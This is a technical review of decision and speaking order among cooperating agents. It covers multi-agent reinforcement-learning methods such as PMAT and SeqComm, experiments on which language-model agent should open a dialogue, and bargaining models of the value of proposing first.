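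With agents ordered by type, JointPPO won more often than MAT in seven of nine StarCraft battles, averaged over five training runs. In MMM2, a hard battle for a mixed team of ten units, it won 97.2% of games to MAT's 88.4%. Liu and Liu then retrained it on MMM2 with the order reversed, randomized, or set by the learned graph. The graph version learned slightly faster, but all four finished with nearly the same win rate, so the order can't explain much of the lead over MAT. Exploration mattered more, since the final win rate fell when Liu and Liu removed the bonus that rewards varied choices.

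Hu and colleagues' PMAT learns the order as part of training. A small network scores each agent from the encoder's description of it. PMAT then draws the order at random using the Plackett-Luce model, a standard way of turning scores into rankings, which gives agents with higher scores a better chance of going early. The model converts each score z into a weight exp(z), draws the first agent with probability proportional to its weight, then draws the second from those remaining in the same way, and so on. If three agents have weights of 3, 2 and 1, the order 1-2-3 has probability 3/6 × 2/3 = 1/3, while the reverse has probability 1/6 × 2/5 = 1/15.

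Random draws make the scores easier to train. If PMAT simply sorted the agents by score, a small change in a score would usually leave the order unchanged, so the network would get no signal about which way to adjust. Agents with nearly equal scores would also keep swapping places. With random draws, PMAT can make an order more likely whenever the joint advantage that follows is positive. After training, it sorts the agents from highest score to lowest instead.

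PMAT's lead over MAT varied a good deal between tasks:

| Task | MAT | PMAT |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, ten identical units against eleven | 97.5% | 99.4% |
| StarCraft, MMM2 | 75.0% | 85.0% |
| Football, pass and shoot (average score) | 0.947 | 0.964 |
| Football, counterattack (average score) | 0.780 | 0.899 |

Hu and colleagues think order matters more in mixed teams, whose members depend on each other in more varied ways. The StarCraft results fit this, although MAT already did so well with identical units that there was little room for improvement. PMAT also beat a version of MAT that used a fully random order in every task they show, and the random version's results varied widely in some tasks, including the counterattack.

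*AOAD-MAT* (Takayama and Fujita, 2025) picks the agents one at a time. The designer chooses the first agent, and the decoder then outputs each agent's action along with a prediction of who should decide next. PPO normally uses the ratio of an action's probability after an update to its probability before. *AOAD-MAT* multiplies this ratio by the same ratio for the choice of next agent, so a good result reinforces both the action and the choice.

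Takayama and Fujita's clearest gain was on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with six joints, each controlled by one agent. AOAD-MAT averaged a reward of 13,686 over five runs, compared with 11,970 for MAT. AOAD-MAT also beat random orders and fixed orders in either direction. A fixed order from the rear foot to the front worked better than the reverse. The StarCraft battles were less informative because MAT could already reach a 100% win rate in them. In one battle, MAT averaged 99.2% over the best half of its evaluations, and AOAD-MAT averaged 95.3%.

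### Letting the agents work out who should lead

In Ding and colleagues' SeqComm, agents set their own order without a central controller. At each step, every agent broadcasts a compressed version of what it observes. Each agent then uses a learned model of the environment to simulate choosing first, with the others following in various random orders. It averages the predicted values of these simulations and broadcasts the result. The agent with the highest value chooses first, and the rest repeat the comparison to fill the remaining places. The agents choose their actions in this order, each sending its choice to those still to decide, and then all act at once.

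Ding and colleagues tested SeqComm on nine StarCraft maps, after cutting each unit's sight range from 9 to 3 and hiding its allies from view. SeqComm won more often than both TarMAC and MAPPO on every map. TarMAC agents share observations but not actions, and MAPPO is a standard PPO method without communication.

Their most useful test compared a version in which agents communicate only with those nearby with one that drew the order at random and another in which agents shared observations but not actions. The full method performed best on all nine maps. On most maps, the random order did worse than sharing no actions, so a poor order can cancel the benefit of knowing what others have decided.

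The results were different in an earlier version, *Multi-Agent Sequential Decision-Making via Communication* (Ding, Su and colleagues, 2022), where fixed and random orders both did worse than SeqComm but still beat TarMAC in most tasks. The tasks, the communication range and the comparison method all changed between the two papers, so it is unclear how often a random order does real harm.

SeqComm also comes with a proof that its joint policy keeps improving during training. But the proof applies to every order, including the random ones that did badly, so a designer can't use it to choose between orders. If the learned model of the environment is inaccurate, the order based on it may be little better than random.

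### How much of the gain comes from the order

Three of the papers that build on MAT give win rates for it on MMM2, which allows a rough comparison:

| Paper | MAT's win rate | New method's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 75.0% | 85.0% |
| Liu and Liu | 88.4% | 97.2% |
| Takayama and Fujita | 100% | 100% |

MAT's result varies by 25 percentage points across papers, more than twice the largest gain in the table. Differences in training length and in how results were summarised may explain much of this spread. Still, with a spread this large, a ten-point gain in one paper is weak evidence for a better ordering method.

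Tuning also accounts for some of the gains. On HalfCheetah, Takayama and Fujita also ran MAT with a tighter limit on policy changes, and its average rose from 11,970 to 12,778, closing nearly half of AOAD-MAT's lead. If the reported spreads are between the five runs, the remaining 908 points are only about 1.2 standard errors and could be due to chance.

Learning the order also requires extra network parts, which might help training even if the order made no difference. A designer could check this by keeping PMAT's scoring network but ignoring its scores when setting the order. Hu and colleagues compared PMAT with MAT under fixed and random orders, which doesn't separate the effect of the order from that of the extra parts. Random orders are also an easier baseline to beat than a good fixed order, because every agent has to learn to act from every position. On HalfCheetah, the fixed orders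 did slightly better than the random ones.

SeqComm's comparison with random ordering is cleaner, since the two versions differ only in how they set the order. The informed-agent example also suggests that order should matter in SeqComm, because each agent sees little and hears only from its neighbours. JointPPO's controller sees everything, and reversing the order changed almost nothing. PMAT's gains fit this pattern less well, so the order probably has some effect on learning even with shared observations, though the evidence for that is weaker.

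The order in which a network receives the agents' observations is another possible source of confusion. Thakur and Singhal (2026), in *Permutation Robustness Is Not Enough*, trained teams of three agents that act simultaneously to spread out over three landmarks. When they shuffled the list of observations, about half of the agents' preferred actions changed, although nothing in the scene had moved. A penalty for such changes cut the figure to 20%. But all three agents then chose the same action 74% of the time, up from 19%, although the task was to cover separate landmarks.

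With four agents, the same penalty led the whole team to choose one action all the time. This run earned the highest reward of the six that Thakur and Singhal tried with four agents, so the failure couldn't be detected from reward. Anyone testing decision orders should therefore keep the input list fixed while changing who decides first, and record how varied the agents' actions are.

### Recent alternatives

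*MASTARS* (2026) puts the least flexible agent first. It creates new training data by rewriting the later part of recorded episodes, one agent at a time. For each agent, it finds the step at which the agent's prospects looked best and regenerates what follows. In a 100-step episode, an agent whose best step was 90 has ten steps to rewrite, so it goes before an agent whose best step was 30. The second agent has 70 steps to rewrite, which gives it more room to adjust to the first and avoid collisions. This rule can conflict with putting the best-informed agent first, since that agent may also be the most adaptable.

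Zhao and colleagues remove the order altogether. The decoder in their Consensus Multi-Agent Transformer (CMAT) refines a list of numbers that represents the team's shared plan, and all the agents then use that plan to choose their actions simultaneously. They object to learned orders because the number of possible orders grows quickly with the number of agents, and because a better order still doesn't guarantee the best joint action. Methods that update agents in sequence are guaranteed only to reach a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can improve the result by changing its action alone. In the climbing game, row 2 with column 2 is a Nash equilibrium, but it gives a reward of 7, while the best joint action gives 11.

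CMAT did better than MAT and PMAT on most tasks in StarCraft, football and MuJoCo. Versions with a further round of training did best on every task, though the extra training makes that comparison less even. The results show that a team with a central controller can do well without ordering its agents.

Zhao and colleagues don't show that CMAT eliminates relative overgeneralisation, nor do they claim that it always finds the best joint action. Its shared plan depends only on the observations, with no random element, so in a one-step game like the climbing game the agents still explore independently. They argue that a bad result counts only against the current plan and doesn't affect the agents' behaviour under other plans, but that isn't guaranteed when one network produces the behaviour for every plan.

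### When no controller can see everything

MAT, JointPPO, PMAT, AOAD-MAT and CMAT all need a controller that receives every agent's observations while the team acts. This is reasonable for a warehouse or a taxi fleet with one operator, but not for robots that lose contact with each other. It also complicates comparisons with MAPPO, whose agents act on their own observations. On MMM2, PMAT won 85.0% of games and MAPPO won 58.8%. MAT, which has the controller but not the learned order, won 75.0%, so learning the order can account for at most 10 of the 26 percentage points between PMAT and MAPPO.

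Without its controller, a team loses both the shared observations and the knowledge of earlier choices. In the informed-agent example, its average reward falls from 1 to 0.5. The second agent can recover all of the lost reward without any message by watching what the first one does, if it has time to wait. Agents can also coordinate without messages on facts that they all observe.

SeqComm replaces the controller with messages, which take time. After the first broadcast, n agents need another n − 1 rounds of short messages to settle the order and pass on their actions. Ding and colleagues (2022) suggest that the method suits slow decisions, such as managing a power grid over minutes or a warehouse's stock over hours. The version that limits communication to nearby agents needs only one comparison of values, but it won less often than the version with full communication.

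### Choosing and checking an order

If a controller sees everything, a fixed order by agent type is a sensible start. The JointPPO results suggest working on exploration before trying a learned order. PMAT is worth trying for mixed teams whose members change roles during the task, such as football players winning and losing the ball. If the agents see different things and can't share them fully, the best-informed agent should go first. If which agent is best informed changes from moment to moment, the agents need a comparison like SeqComm's, provided they have time for it.

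To test whether the order is limiting a team's performance, a designer can retrain the team with the order reversed, using several random seeds for each order. If reversing the order changes the results no more than changing the seed does, a more elaborate ordering method is unlikely to help much.

Relative overgeneralisation needs a different check, because it can trap a team whatever the order of the agents. The designer can make the leader take an action it has abandoned, train the followers until they respond well to it, and compare the reward with what the team earned before. In the climbing game, the reward for row 1 would rise from −6.33 to 11. Large teams have too many actions to test them all, but the designer can start with those the leader dropped early in training after a few very bad results.

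## Choosing who opens when language-model agents work together

Language-model agents usually coordinate by talking before they act. Whoever speaks first can propose a plan and settle how the group describes the task, such as whether the first number in "(1, 2)" is the row or the column. A poor first message can therefore hold back a strong partner. A designer can choose which agent speaks first, let the agents compete for the role, or have every agent write a draft before it sees anyone else's.

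### How agents get the floor

Fixed rotation is the simplest rule. The program calls the agents in a set order, adds each message to a transcript, and returns to the first agent once all have spoken. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (Kaesberg, 2024) describes one version in which every agent reads the whole transcript and another in which each agent reads only the previous message. Rotation needs one model call per message, but an agent can't correct a mistake until its turn.

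A separate model can act as moderator, reading the transcript after each message and naming the next speaker, so it also picks the opener. The moderator can direct a question to the agent best placed to answer it, but this requires a second model call per message and depends on the moderator's judgement. Other moderators only pass on information. In Kaesberg's moderated discussions, the other agents can talk only to the moderator, and only the moderator sees every message.

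Agents can also bid for turns. *Think-Before-Speak* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses bidding to simulate town hall meetings. At each step, every agent privately updates its view of the discussion, its willingness to speak, and its estimate of how many seconds it needs to respond. The program gives the turn to the fastest willing agent, and the others hear what it says before the next step. Ten agents would make 300 private updates to produce 30 messages, whereas rotation would need 30 calls. The study measured participation, not the quality of decisions. Disagreement made agents more willing to speak, but which of the willing agents spoke depended mainly on how the program allocated turns.

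Tanaka, Uchiyama and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What to Say*, base the bid on what the agent would say. They built their agent for Werewolf, a game in which players with hidden roles try to eliminate the opposing team. The agent thinks of several points it could make and scores each from 1 to 5, based on factors such as relevance, timing and risk. If nobody in particular is expected to speak, it speaks when its best point scores at least 4.0. Interrupting someone else's turn requires a score of 4.3. Because each copy of the agent waits ten seconds before breaking a silence, all the copies would speak at once, so the researchers added a random delay.

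A bid measures how much an agent wants to speak, which may have little to do with how much it knows. Kaesberg notes that language models tend to be overconfident in their answers, and agents with competing interests also have a reason to bid too high. A limit on messages discourages high bids, because winning a turn uses up a message. The Werewolf contest, for example, allows each agent four messages per game day.

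The remaining option is to have no opener. Each agent answers alone, then sees all the other answers at once and revises its own. After several such rounds, the agents vote or a judge model decides. Kaesberg tested this on StrategyQA, a set of questions that take several steps of reasoning:

| Procedure | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One agent drafts an answer and the others respond in turn | 58.3% |
| Every agent drafts an answer, then they respond in turn | 62.8% |
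| Every agent drafts an answer, with no turns afterwards | 65.7% |

Most of the gain came from the independent drafts. When only one agent drafted, the others tended to polish its answer instead of offering their own. However, telling agents to share their reasoning but withhold their answers reduced accuracy to 51.9%, so hiding the first answer is not enough to raise accuracy.

These results come from one set of questions and a small 2024 model, Llama 3 8B. With the larger 70B version, group discussion seldom beat a single model reasoning step by step. Kaesberg also cites earlier studies in which the form of the discussion made little difference to accuracy.

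Removing the turn order can also increase computing time. Agents that speak in a fixed order can stop as soon as enough of them in a row accept an answer, and they often did so within one or two rounds. These discussions used roughly five times the computing time of a single model reasoning step by step, while discussions that ended with a vote or a judge used roughly 15 times as much. Both figures include time spent waiting in a queue.

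### Two agents with half a maze each

Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, tested 32 models on a task that requires information from a partner. Two agents received copies of the same six-by-six maze, each with about half the squares hidden. Together the copies showed the whole maze. The agents had to agree on every move and could exchange up to 50 messages in any format. Another model then extracted the agreed route from the transcript, and a program checked it against the maze.

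The score is (a − b)/a, where a is the shortest distance from start to goal and b is the distance left from the last valid position to the goal. Agents that stop two steps short on an eight-step route score 0.75, and agents that reach the goal score 1.

Davidson and colleagues first had each model solve mazes alone. About half the models were nearly perfect with a complete map, and about a third did clearly worse when they had to combine two half-maps. Each model then worked with a copy of itself in 100 dialogues, and almost all of them did worse than they had alone. Distilled models, which are small models trained to imitate larger ones, often had the most trouble. GPT-5 scored 0.99 with a copy of itself, while the distilled GPT-5 nano scored 0.38. GPT-4.1 mini could solve mazes alone but scored 0.39 with its copy, and the pair reached the goal in only 1% of dialogues.

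Grading problems explain a little of this gap. Two Claude Sonnet 4 agents sometimes split up to explore, which the grader counted as failure, so their score of 0.48 is probably too low. The smallest models' low scores are harder to explain this way, because many of these models never shared their maps.

The researchers then paired different models and varied which one opened. These are some of the results, with each model's score alongside its own copy in brackets:

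| Stronger model | Weaker model | Score if stronger opens | Score if weaker opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini (0.90) | GPT-4.1 mini (0.39) | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5 mini (0.86) | GPT-5 nano (0.38) | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| o3 (0.88) | GPT-4.1 mini (0.39) | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| o3 (0.88) | GPT-4.1 (0.55) | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5 mini (0.86) | GPT-4.1 (0.55) | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.84) | Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.76) | 0.77 | 0.85 |

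Davidson and colleagues report results in both orders for 33 pairs of different models. When the model with the higher own-copy score opened, 25 pairs did better, six did worse and two did the same. The median gain was 0.06, which is smaller than the margin of error for many individual pairs. Letting the stronger model open therefore helps more often than not, but the gain is usually small and a designer can't assume it for a particular pair.

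The first messages suggest why the opener matters. OpenAI's o3 set out a coordinate system, shared its map, asked for the missing squares and proposed a first move. GPT-4.1 mini explained the map's symbols but didn't say how it would refer to positions. When GPT-4.1 mini opened, o3 partly copied its style and planned only a few moves ahead. Across a sample of 53 pairings, dialogues in which the agents planned more than three moves ahead scored 0.75 on average, compared with 0.47 for the rest. Pairs that did more to establish a common picture of the maze also scored higher (correlation 0.69). These are correlations, and they may arise because more capable models do both things more.

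A model that is better at solving mazes is not always the better opener. Gemini 2.5 Pro tends to write short messages, which worked with a copy of itself but gave weaker partners too little guidance. When paired with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, it scored 0.54 as opener, while the weaker but wordier Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.71.

Working together, GPT-5 mini and GPT-4.1 reached the goal in 54% of dialogues when GPT-4.1 opened and 36% when GPT-5 mini did (each ±8 points). Grading may also have contributed to this difference, because the grader did not recognise a coordinate format that GPT-5 sometimes used.

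### Opening with a stronger model, then handing over

A stronger model can write the opening and then be replaced by a weaker one, a method Davidson and colleagues call relay inference. They designed it for a company that can't choose its partner's model. If the partner uses GPT-4.1 mini, the company can have o3 write the first message and, after the partner replies, have its own copy of GPT-4.1 mini continue from the transcript.

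The researchers tried handing over after two, four, six and eight messages, with at least 100 dialogues for each. A single message from o3 substantially improved results for both GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. o3 had seen only half the maze by then, so it couldn't have supplied the full route. Its message mainly set the coordinates and the starting point, which gave the weaker models a format to follow.

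In the reverse experiment, two weak models started and o3 replaced one of them later. The later o3 joined, the less it helped, probably because it again adopted the style already in use. Using a strong model at the start is therefore better than keeping it in reserve for when things go wrong.

Relay inference also costs little to run. Dialogues usually took 20 to 40 messages, so in a dialogue of 30, o3 would write one message instead of 15. If the same designer builds both agents, an agreed map format in their prompts might achieve much of the same benefit without a strong model. Agents from different companies have no shared prompt, so the opening message has to establish the format.

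The evidence covers one strong model, two weak ones and a task in which notation matters a lot. The benefit may also shrink as models improve. GPT-5 pairs lost hardly any performance even on ten-by-ten mazes, so a better opener could help them only a little.

### Staying with the first plan

In the maze, both agents want the same outcome, whereas *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) studies agents whose goals partly conflict. Two agents share a limited supply of resources, such as wood, stone and gold. Each has three private projects that need particular combinations of resources and earn different rewards. Each agent can send up to five messages, and then both choose their purchases simultaneously. If their combined requests exceed the supply of any resource, both get nothing.

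The study covered 720 games of four rounds each, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash in every pairing. Each agent's goal was to maximise its own reward. To set the degree of conflict, the researchers divided the best possible joint reward by the sum of what each agent could earn with the resources to itself. A ratio of 1 means both agents can get their best result, and a ratio of 0.5 means they can get only half that sum together.

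The researchers kept only scenarios in which every model, working alone with full information, found the best joint allocation at the first attempt. Pairs still often missed it. This table gives the joint reward they earned as a percentage of the best possible:

| Pair | Ratio 0.5 (most conflict) | Ratio 0.8 | Ratio 1 (no conflict) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini with its copy | 68.2% | 85.6% | 94.0% |
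| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its copy | 63.7% | 79.4% | 91.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash with its copy | 56.8% | 61.2% | 76.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini | 79.8% | 89.7% | 97.9% |
| GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash | 74.0% | 77.4% | 87.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.8% | 74.1% | 85.1% |
| Average | 67.7% | 77.9% | 88.6% |

Talking helped a great deal. Without messages, models paired with copies of themselves earned only 18.0% of the best joint reward when conflict was highest. But the agents often settled on an allocation too early. When a pair had earned less than it could have without exceeding the supply, and then faced the same projects again, it repeated the same allocation 29.2% of the time. The rate was 40.7% when agents kept their memory of each other and 15.9% when the researchers reset one agent's memory after every round.

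Agents also defaulted to equal splits, asking for identical amounts of a shared resource in 12.5% of rounds. Nearly half of those rounds missed the best joint result. An equal split is easy to agree on, but it doesn't give more to the agent that has more use for the resource.

Yao and colleagues measured deference to the first proposal by checking whether the responder bought exactly what that proposal had assigned to it. Explicit proposals, such as "you take six stone", appeared in 12.9% of rounds, usually in the first message, before the agents had exchanged any information. In the first round of games with fixed projects, responders followed 20.4% of them exactly. Over all rounds, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 44%, Qwen 3.5 Flash 32% and GPT-5 mini 21%. The researchers connect this deference with first-proposal bias in price negotiations, where the final price shifts towards the opening offer.

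They conclude that such deference leads to poor outcomes more often than not, but their figures support this only for games in which the projects changed every round. In those games, about 41% of the proposals that responders followed led to the best joint result. In games with fixed projects, the share was about 52% overall and about 60% in the first round. The average over all rounds of the study, with or without a proposal, was also 52%. Showing that deference does harm would require comparing proposals that agents accepted with similar ones they refused.

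In 120 further games, the researchers told GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash about each other's projects from the start. The pair's share of the best joint reward rose from 79.6% to 85.3%, and equal splits that missed the best result fell from 5.0% of rounds to 1.7%. But the extra information didn't make the agents reconsider poor allocations, and repeats of a poor allocation rose from 23.1% to 46.7%. A rule that requires a counter-proposal before anyone can accept might help more than extra information.

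Each configuration ran twice with the first speaker swapped, so an advantage from speaking first would not distort the comparison between models. The percentages in the table average over both orders and therefore don't show how much of an advantage the first speaker had.

### The ablest agent first, or independent drafts

Debates in which agents try to agree on the right answer also support letting the strongest agent open. *When Order Matters* (2026) put one strong agent with two weak ones. The strong agent's influence on the final majority answer was 21 percentage points greater when it spoke first than when it spoke last, and the group was also more accurate. The gain in accuracy didn't vary significantly with how much stronger the agent was. But if speaking first itself adds influence, a weak or mistaken opener would benefit too.

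A simple calculation shows when independent drafts are safer. Suppose three agents answer a question that has two possible answers. The ablest is right with probability s and each of the others with probability q, and their errors are independent. If the ablest opens and the others always follow it, the group is right with probability s. If all three draft separately and take a majority vote, the vote beats the opener when

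s < q² / (q² + (1 − q)²).

With q = 0.6, the threshold is about 0.69. An opener that is right 80% of the time does better than the vote, which is right 74% of the time, but an opener that is right 65% of the time does worse than the vote's 67%. The designer therefore needs an opener that is clearly better than the other agents and must know which agent that is.

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which makes the vote less useful than this calculation suggests. Real agents also don't always follow the opener, and a good discussion can correct a bad start. Kaesberg's experiment supported independent drafts, but all its agents used the same model, so it couldn't test putting a much more capable agent first.

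The maze results favour a strong opener for a different reason. Neither agent can draft a reliable route from half a map, and if both write openings, they might use incompatible coordinates that a vote can't combine. In tasks like this, the agents first need a common way to describe what they see, and one clear message provides it more easily than several competing ones.

The two approaches can also be combined. Each agent could write a private draft before the most capable one opens. The others would then have to point out where their drafts differ from its proposal. This would keep the benefits of a clear opening while making it harder for the others to simply agree. It adds one model call per agent, which is little extra computation in a long dialogue. If the agents' abilities are unknown or nearly equal and each can answer alone, separate drafts and a vote are the better starting point.

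### Testing whether the opener matters

A designer can test how the choice of opener affects a group by running the same tasks twice, with a different agent opening each time, and comparing the results task by task. Everything else should stay fixed, including the models, prompts, message limit, grader and each agent's information. In the maze, for example, each agent should keep the same half of the map when the opener changes.

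Prompt wording can have a larger effect than order, so it needs particular care. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) gave models two opposing personas in one prompt. Swapping the order of the personas had little effect, but changing how the prompt combined them often changed how the model handled the conflict. If an agent gets a different prompt when it opens, a test of turn order can't separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of going first.

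Swapping two agents can also change who speaks last. When two agents alternate for an even number of messages, the one that opens never speaks last. The designer can run some dialogues with one extra message to test whether the effect comes from speaking last rather than first. In a group of three, the designer can isolate the effect of opening more cleanly by moving the strong agent from first to second, with a weak agent still last, than by moving it from first to last.

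Speaking orders should be compared by their final results, because early differences can disappear. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) tested all six speaking orders for a neutral, a Republican and a Democratic agent. In the early rounds, all the agents leaned further right when the Republican spoke first and further left when the Democrat did. By the closing remarks, their attitudes tended to be the same whether a partisan agent or the neutral one had opened.

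Small tests of which agent should open can easily mislead. If a pair succeeds about half the time, 50 dialogues in each order give a 95% margin of error of about 20 percentage points on the difference in success rates. About 190 dialogues in each order would reduce this to 10 points, and using the same tasks in both orders should narrow it further. Repeating one order unchanged shows how much the results vary by chance.

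If the agents are copies with the same information, the designer learns nothing from swapping their order. The designer can instead ask each agent for a private proposal before the dialogue starts and look at the cases where the two proposals differ. If order has no effect, the final plan in those cases should match the opener's proposal about as often as the other agent's.

A designer can test whether responders judge proposals on their merits by keeping the same opener and replacing its first proposal with a worse one. If the responders accept the worse proposal nearly as often as the original, the group needs independent drafts or a required counter-proposal, no matter which agent opens.

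## What the right to propose is worth when interests differ

In the maze, both agents wanted to reach the goal, so a good opener helped them both. When interests differ, the proposer can also pick the plan that suits it best. The right to propose is worth the difference between what an agent earns as proposer and as responder. In the two-plan game, that difference is 3 − 1 = 2 per encounter, so an owner who cares only about its own agent's payoff would give up as much as 2 for the first move, or waste that much competing for it.

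### From one offer to many

In the ultimatum game, one agent proposes how to split a total of 1, and the other accepts or refuses. If it refuses, both get their fallback outcomes. If the responder's fallback is 0 and it cares only about its own payoff, it accepts any positive amount, so the proposer keeps nearly everything. If the responder's fallback is 0.3, the proposer has to offer 0.3 and keeps 0.7. With fallbacks f₁ and f₂, the right to propose is worth 1 − f₁ − f₂, which is the entire gain from agreeing.

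The proposer loses much of this advantage if the responder can make a counter-offer. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, two agents take turns proposing, with no limit on the number of rounds, and each round of delay multiplies the value of the total by a discount factor d, which is below 1. If whoever proposes keeps a share x, a responder that refuses can get x as the next proposer, which is worth dx to it now. The current proposer therefore has to offer dx and keeps 1 − dx. Setting x = 1 − dx gives x = 1/(1 + d), the share that *Information Bargaining* (2025) gives for the proposer. The responder gets d/(1 + d), and they agree in the first round.

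| Discount factor | Proposer's share | Responder's share | Value of proposing first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 0.9 | 0.526 | 0.474 | 0.053 |
| 0.99 | 0.503 | 0.497 | 0.005 |

Proposing first is worth a lot only when delay greatly reduces the value of an agreement. If the proposer has a discount factor of d₁ and the responder has d₂, the proposer's share is (1 − d₂)/(1 − d₁d₂). An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 facing one with 0.4 gets a share of 0.94 if it proposes first and 0.84 if it proposes second, so its patience is worth far more to it than the first move.

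A deadline changes these results. Suppose both discount factors are 0.9 and there are only two rounds. The second agent could take everything in the last round, which is worth 0.9 to it now, so the first agent keeps only 0.1. With three rounds, the first agent also makes the last offer and gets 0.91. With ten rounds, the second agent makes the last offer, and the first gets 0.34. A designer who limits the number of rounds therefore also chooses who makes the final offer, and making the final offer can be worth more than going first when delay reduces payoffs only slightly.

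### Three or more agents

Baron and Ferejohn's model draws a new proposer at random in each round. If three agents are equally likely to be drawn, with majority rule and no discounting, each expects 1/3 of the total before any draw, so an agent will vote for a proposal that gives it 1/3. The proposer needs only one vote besides its own, so it offers one agent 1/3, offers the other nothing and keeps 2/3.

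Each agent has a 1/3 chance of proposing and earning 2/3, and a 1/3 chance of being the partner and earning 1/3. Its expected share is therefore 1/3, which is consistent with the partner accepting that amount. With five agents, the proposer gives two agents 1/5 each for their votes and keeps 3/5. The proposer's advantage over the average share grows with group size because it can leave out nearly half of the agents.

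Unanimity removes that option. Let pᵢ be agent i's recognition probability, and let vᵢ be the share it expects before the draw. A responder accepts d times what it expects from the next round. Since all the expected shares add up to 1, agent i keeps 1 − d(1 − vᵢ) if it proposes and gets dvᵢ if it doesn't. So

vᵢ = pᵢ[1 − d(1 − vᵢ)] + (1 − pᵢ)dvᵢ = pᵢ(1 − d) + dvᵢ,

and therefore vᵢ = pᵢ whenever d is below 1. An agent that proposes half the time expects half the total, however patient everyone is. If delay costs nothing but each refusal may end the talks, the agents expect their fallbacks plus the same proportions of whatever gain remains. A rule that draws among agents rather than owners thus rewards an owner for entering duplicates.

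Under unanimity, proposing in a given round adds only 1 − d to an agent's share, where d is the discount factor. The rest is divided according to each agent's chance of proposing in future rounds. With three equally likely proposers and d = 0.9, the current proposer gets 0.4 and the others get 0.3 each. As d approaches 1, all three shares approach 1/3.

The next table compares rules for three agents that must all accept a proposal, with a discount factor of 0.9 and fallbacks of 0. The entry for rotation without a deadline is for agents that don't react to earlier refusals, since other equilibria are possible if they do.

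| Rule | First proposer | Second in order | Third in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent always proposes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed rotation, no deadline | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Fixed order, three rounds | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| New random draw each round | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The last row has no set order, so its second and third columns show the two responders. The random draw gives the same shares with or without a deadline, because nobody knows in advance who will make the last offer. In the fixed order with three rounds, everyone knows that the third agent could claim everything at the end, so the others have to offer it a share to get it to agree earlier.

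Majority rule reverses the effect of a known order. *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (Agranov, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes three people, Alice, Bob and Carol, who propose in that order and don't discount the future. Assume that all their fallbacks are 0. In round three, Carol would take everything. In round two, Bob would therefore leave Carol out, win Alice's vote by offering her next to nothing, and keep the rest. Carol can foresee that Bob would leave her out, so in round one she accepts next to nothing from Alice, who keeps the rest.

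The first proposer can do this even if the group learns who each proposer is only one round ahead. If nobody knows who will propose next, the first proposer's share falls back to 2/3. A designer using majority rule should hide the order and draw each proposer only when needed. For joint actions that need every agent, the unanimity results are the better guide.

### Drawing lots for the initiative

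These models assume that a refusal leaves everyone with a fixed fallback. But an agent that shares a road or a workspace with others may simply act, and the others then have to respond as best they can. The ROSE (random-order surplus extraction) value is a way to divide the gains in such games when agents can pay each other. It averages over which agent commits to an action first.

Suppose agent 1 leads. Once it has committed to an action, agent 2 can choose the reply that is best for itself. Agent 1 can pay it to choose the reply with the largest total payoff instead, and the payment only has to make up agent 2's loss. What is left for agent 1 is its extractable surplus:

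S₁ = the maximum, over agent 1's actions, of (largest total payoff after that action − agent 2's best payoff after that action).

Agent 2 then offers to guarantee S₁ to agent 1 if both switch to the joint action with the largest total payoff of all, M. It keeps the remaining M − S₁. If agent 2 leads, the roles reverse. With equal chances of leading, the ROSE values are

agent 1: M/2 + (S₁ − S₂)/2, and agent 2: M/2 + (S₂ − S₁)/2.

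In the two-plan game, M is 4. If agent 1 leads with plan A, agent 2 can earn 1 with its best reply, so agent 1 can extract 4 − 1 = 3. Leading with plan B would leave agent 1 only 4 − 3 = 1. The leader therefore gets 3 and the follower gets 1, and the average is 2 each. A proposer in the ultimatum game could demand all 4 because a refusal would leave its partner with nothing, but the leader here can't take away the 1 that the follower earns by going along.

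Payments have a larger effect when one plan has a higher total payoff. If agent 2's payoff from plan B rises to 5, plan B is worth 6 in total and plan A is still worth 4. Without payments, agent 1 would lead with plan A, and the group would get 2 less than from plan B. If the agents can make payments, they carry out plan B whoever leads. When agent 1 leads, agent 2 pays it 2 and both end with 3. When agent 2 leads, it gets 5 and agent 1 gets 1. The ROSE values are 2 for agent 1 and 4 for agent 2.

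Someone has to assign the initiative, because agents may not agree on who has it. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. An agent that has already committed to going straight can reason that its opponent's best reply is to swerve, and that any threat to do otherwise is a bluff. This works against an opponent that reacts to the commitment, but two agents that both reason this way crash, each convinced that it moved first and that the other should have swerved. In the two-plan game, each would insist on its own favourite plan and both would get 0. A coin toss that both accept prevents this, and neither has to abandon its policy of ignoring threats.

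The ROSE value also reduces the reward for threats. Suppose agent 1 gains a button that destroys some of agent 2's payoff whatever agent 2 does. Pressing it lowers the total and agent 2's best payoff by the same amount, so the button adds nothing to S₁ and agent 2 has no reason to make concessions to prevent its use.

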